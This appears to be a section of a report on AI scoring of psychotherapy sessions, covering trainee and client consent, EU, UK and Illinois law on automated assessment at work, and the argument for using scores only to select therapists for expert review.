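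Software that a clinic bought for another purpose can also produce scores. The Society's work group notes that AI note-taking programs could track signs of a trainee's competence, such as how much of a session the trainee spends talking, across placements. A trainee who agreed to the program to save time on paperwork might not expect this.

Trainees may also find it hard to refuse. Kleine, Kokje and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*, showed 206 psychology students and trainee psychotherapists a feedback tool modelled on CORE-MI. Participants were more likely to say they would use it if they thought people important to them would want them to, and less likely if they were anxious about AI. Trust in the tool made no difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors.

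The survey asked about intentions, and none of the participants had to use anything. Still, it suggests that a high rate of voluntary use would not show that trainees trust the scores, since some may take part because they think their supervisors expect it.

A clinic could make the separation between learning and appraisal harder to undo by giving managers only group averages, letting therapists decide which session reports to share, and deleting the reports after a few months. The work group recommends setting out the limits on AI in the written supervision agreement, so that both sides have a clear standard. A therapist could then show that the agreement had been broken if a score turned up in an appraisal. Group averages also need care, because the average for a team of two reveals a lot about each member.

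### Clients' consent

The recording is part of the client's treatment as much as the therapist's training, and clients often say no to automated assessment. Few agreed to it in Malins and colleagues' study in England, though the abstract gives no exact number. The plain summary of the results in the Health Research Authority's *Automated Feedback on Psychological Therapies* reports that many clients had concerns about AI and about trusting the system.

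Uptake was low even though six to eight people with experience of therapy advised the researchers throughout. Andrews, Rawsthorne and colleagues had earlier held three workshops on the design of an automated feedback tool with 12 patients, carers, psychologists, trainers and managers (*Involving psychological therapy stakeholders in responsible research*, 2022). But only three of the 12 were patients or carers, and all three already knew one of the researchers from previous projects. People who volunteer to advise on research may be much more comfortable with it than people who have come for help with depression.

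In the Washington programme, counsellors recorded 426 sessions in nine months, about 5% of the roughly 7,920 they could have held. The true share is somewhat higher because six of the 11 counsellors left during the pilot. Few sessions were recorded partly because some clients refused, but also because counsellors were busy and one had trouble remembering to press record. Individual counsellors recorded between 0 and 125 sessions.

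Such a small and uneven sample is good enough for practice, since a therapist can learn from any session, but it is a poor basis for judging staff. Counsellors in the focus groups said that consent depended partly on the client, for instance on whether they had paranoid thoughts. A therapist who treats many suspicious clients would have fewer scored sessions, and those sessions would come from the clients who were easiest to work with. If scores affected pay, therapists would also have a reason to ask for consent only from clients with whom they were doing well.

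Clients were also more willing to be recorded when counsellors explained that the recording was about the counsellor's skills rather than the client's problems. Some saw it as a way to help other patients, and one counsellor remembered hearing "If it helps somebody behind me I will do it". A client who agrees for this reason has not agreed to provide evidence for a disciplinary case, so a clinic that later wants to use the recording that way needs to ask again.

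Consent may not be entirely free either. Counselling was compulsory for patients in the Washington programme, which also supplied their methadone or buprenorphine. Peavy and colleagues don't report that anyone felt pressured, but a patient who depends on a clinic for medication could reasonably wonder whether refusing would cause trouble. The Society's work group says clients should have a real chance to decline and, for AI note-taking, that declining should have no consequences.

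Patients interviewed for *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy* also considered it essential that therapists understand the technology, but did not stress understanding it themselves. A therapist who doesn't know whether managers can see the scores, or how long the company keeps the recording, cannot fully explain what the client is consenting to. The limits on use therefore have to be in place before anyone asks for consent.

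### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest, classing AI as high-risk if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate people's performance at work, or to evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training. This covers software that scores employed therapists for their clinic or trainees for their college, but probably not software that a self-employed therapist buys for private use.

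Calling the software assistive would not exempt a vendor from these duties. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not if they profile people. Its definition of profiling, taken from EU data protection law, includes automated analysis of a person's performance at work, and so covers automated fidelity scoring.

The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell workers about the system before using it. A manager who has never used the CTS-Psy would probably lack the competence to oversee automated CTS-Psy scores.

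Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A clinic should check the amended text before relying on these duties.

Since February 2025, a separate ban has forbidden AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, it covers inferences from biometric data such as the voice or face, but not from text alone. A transcript-based empathy rating therefore seems to be allowed. The Lyssn report that Peavy and colleagues describe also displayed how aroused each speaker's voice sounded. In Europe, such a feature could break the ban if vocal arousal counts as an emotion, at least when an employer applies it to the therapist.

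EU data protection law comes closest to the assistive-only rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Dismissal would clearly qualify. The word "solely" raises the same problem as "sole" in the Society's guidance, but the EU's Court of Justice has narrowed the loophole. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a manager's signature would not be a defence for a clinic that nearly always follows the software, although the court has not ruled on skill scores.

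The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits fully automated decisions in more cases than EU law does. People keep the right to contest such a decision and to have a human intervene.

American law is more scattered. In August 2025, Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which restricts AI in therapy. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. If they use AI for support work on recorded sessions, they must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get consent.

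The Illinois Act is about treatment and does not mention software that scores therapists, so it is unclear whether the Act covers it. A clinic could argue that staff assessment falls outside the Act. But if feedback on a session counts as support for the therapy, the consent rule would apply, and the ban on detecting mental states might cover software that also analyses the client's speech.

An Illinois employment law is a better fit, although it isn't about therapy. Since January 2026, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers must also tell staff when they use AI for these decisions. A therapist whose accent lowered their scores might have a claim if the accent was linked to national origin. The claim would be difficult to prove because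 hardly anyone has measured whether scoring errors differ between groups.

US federal privacy law mainly protects the recordings. The Society's work group explains that a vendor handling identifiable patient information must sign a formal agreement with the clinic, and that a university trainee's scores may count as protected educational records. These rules restrict who can see the data, but they do not stop an employer who lawfully holds a score from using it.

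### The case for looser limits

Most therapists currently get no assessment based on their sessions, and strict limits on automated scoring could keep it that way. *From innovation to implementation* (2026), a paper on CBT training, argues that AI could reduce the time and cost of supervision if suitable safeguards are in place. If every use of a score required a full expert rating, clinics would save little and might go back to reviewing no sessions. A therapist who was harming clients could then go unnoticed.

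Managers also judge staff without software, often on worse evidence. Supervisors in the Washington programme said they assessed counsellors mainly by reviewing their paperwork. One pointed out that good notes show that someone can document, but not what kind of counsellor they are. Even a moderately accurate score based on what happened in sessions could improve on this. Peavy and colleagues add that counsellors might welcome a measure that seemed less open to favouritism.

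Human ratings have known biases too. The Society's work group lists three in the usual end-of-term evaluations of trainees: supervisors give too much weight to recent events, let one good or bad quality influence their ratings of the others, and mark leniently. It adds that trainees from underrepresented backgrounds already face racism and other forms of oppression in training.

Software does not necessarily remove these biases, since developers often train it on human ratings. The raters in Flemotomos and colleagues' study usually knew the therapist's clinic and stage of training. This information improved the classifier, but the researchers could not tell whether that was because it reflected real differences in quality or the raters' expectations. In calibration exercises, raters without the information agreed closely with the one who had it (0.84, where 1 is perfect), which is some evidence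 against bias but does not settle the question. A biased score is harder to challenge if people believe that computers are impartial.

These arguments support using scores to choose which therapists to review, but not to determine what happens to them. Suppose a service with 100 therapists uses average scores to pick out the ten who seem weakest, and an expert rates two sessions by each. At Philadelphia's prices, this would cost $2,000 to $2,500, compared with $20,000 to $25,000 for two sessions by all 100. The expert should rate sessions drawn at random from each therapist's recordings, without seeing the scores, so that the software used to pick out the therapists doesn't also affect the evidence used to judge them.

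Even then, the service would miss struggling therapists whom the software rated highly, so it should also include a few therapists picked at random. A good score should never be enough to close a client's complaint, because software that scores fidelity may be unable to detect what the client is complaining about.
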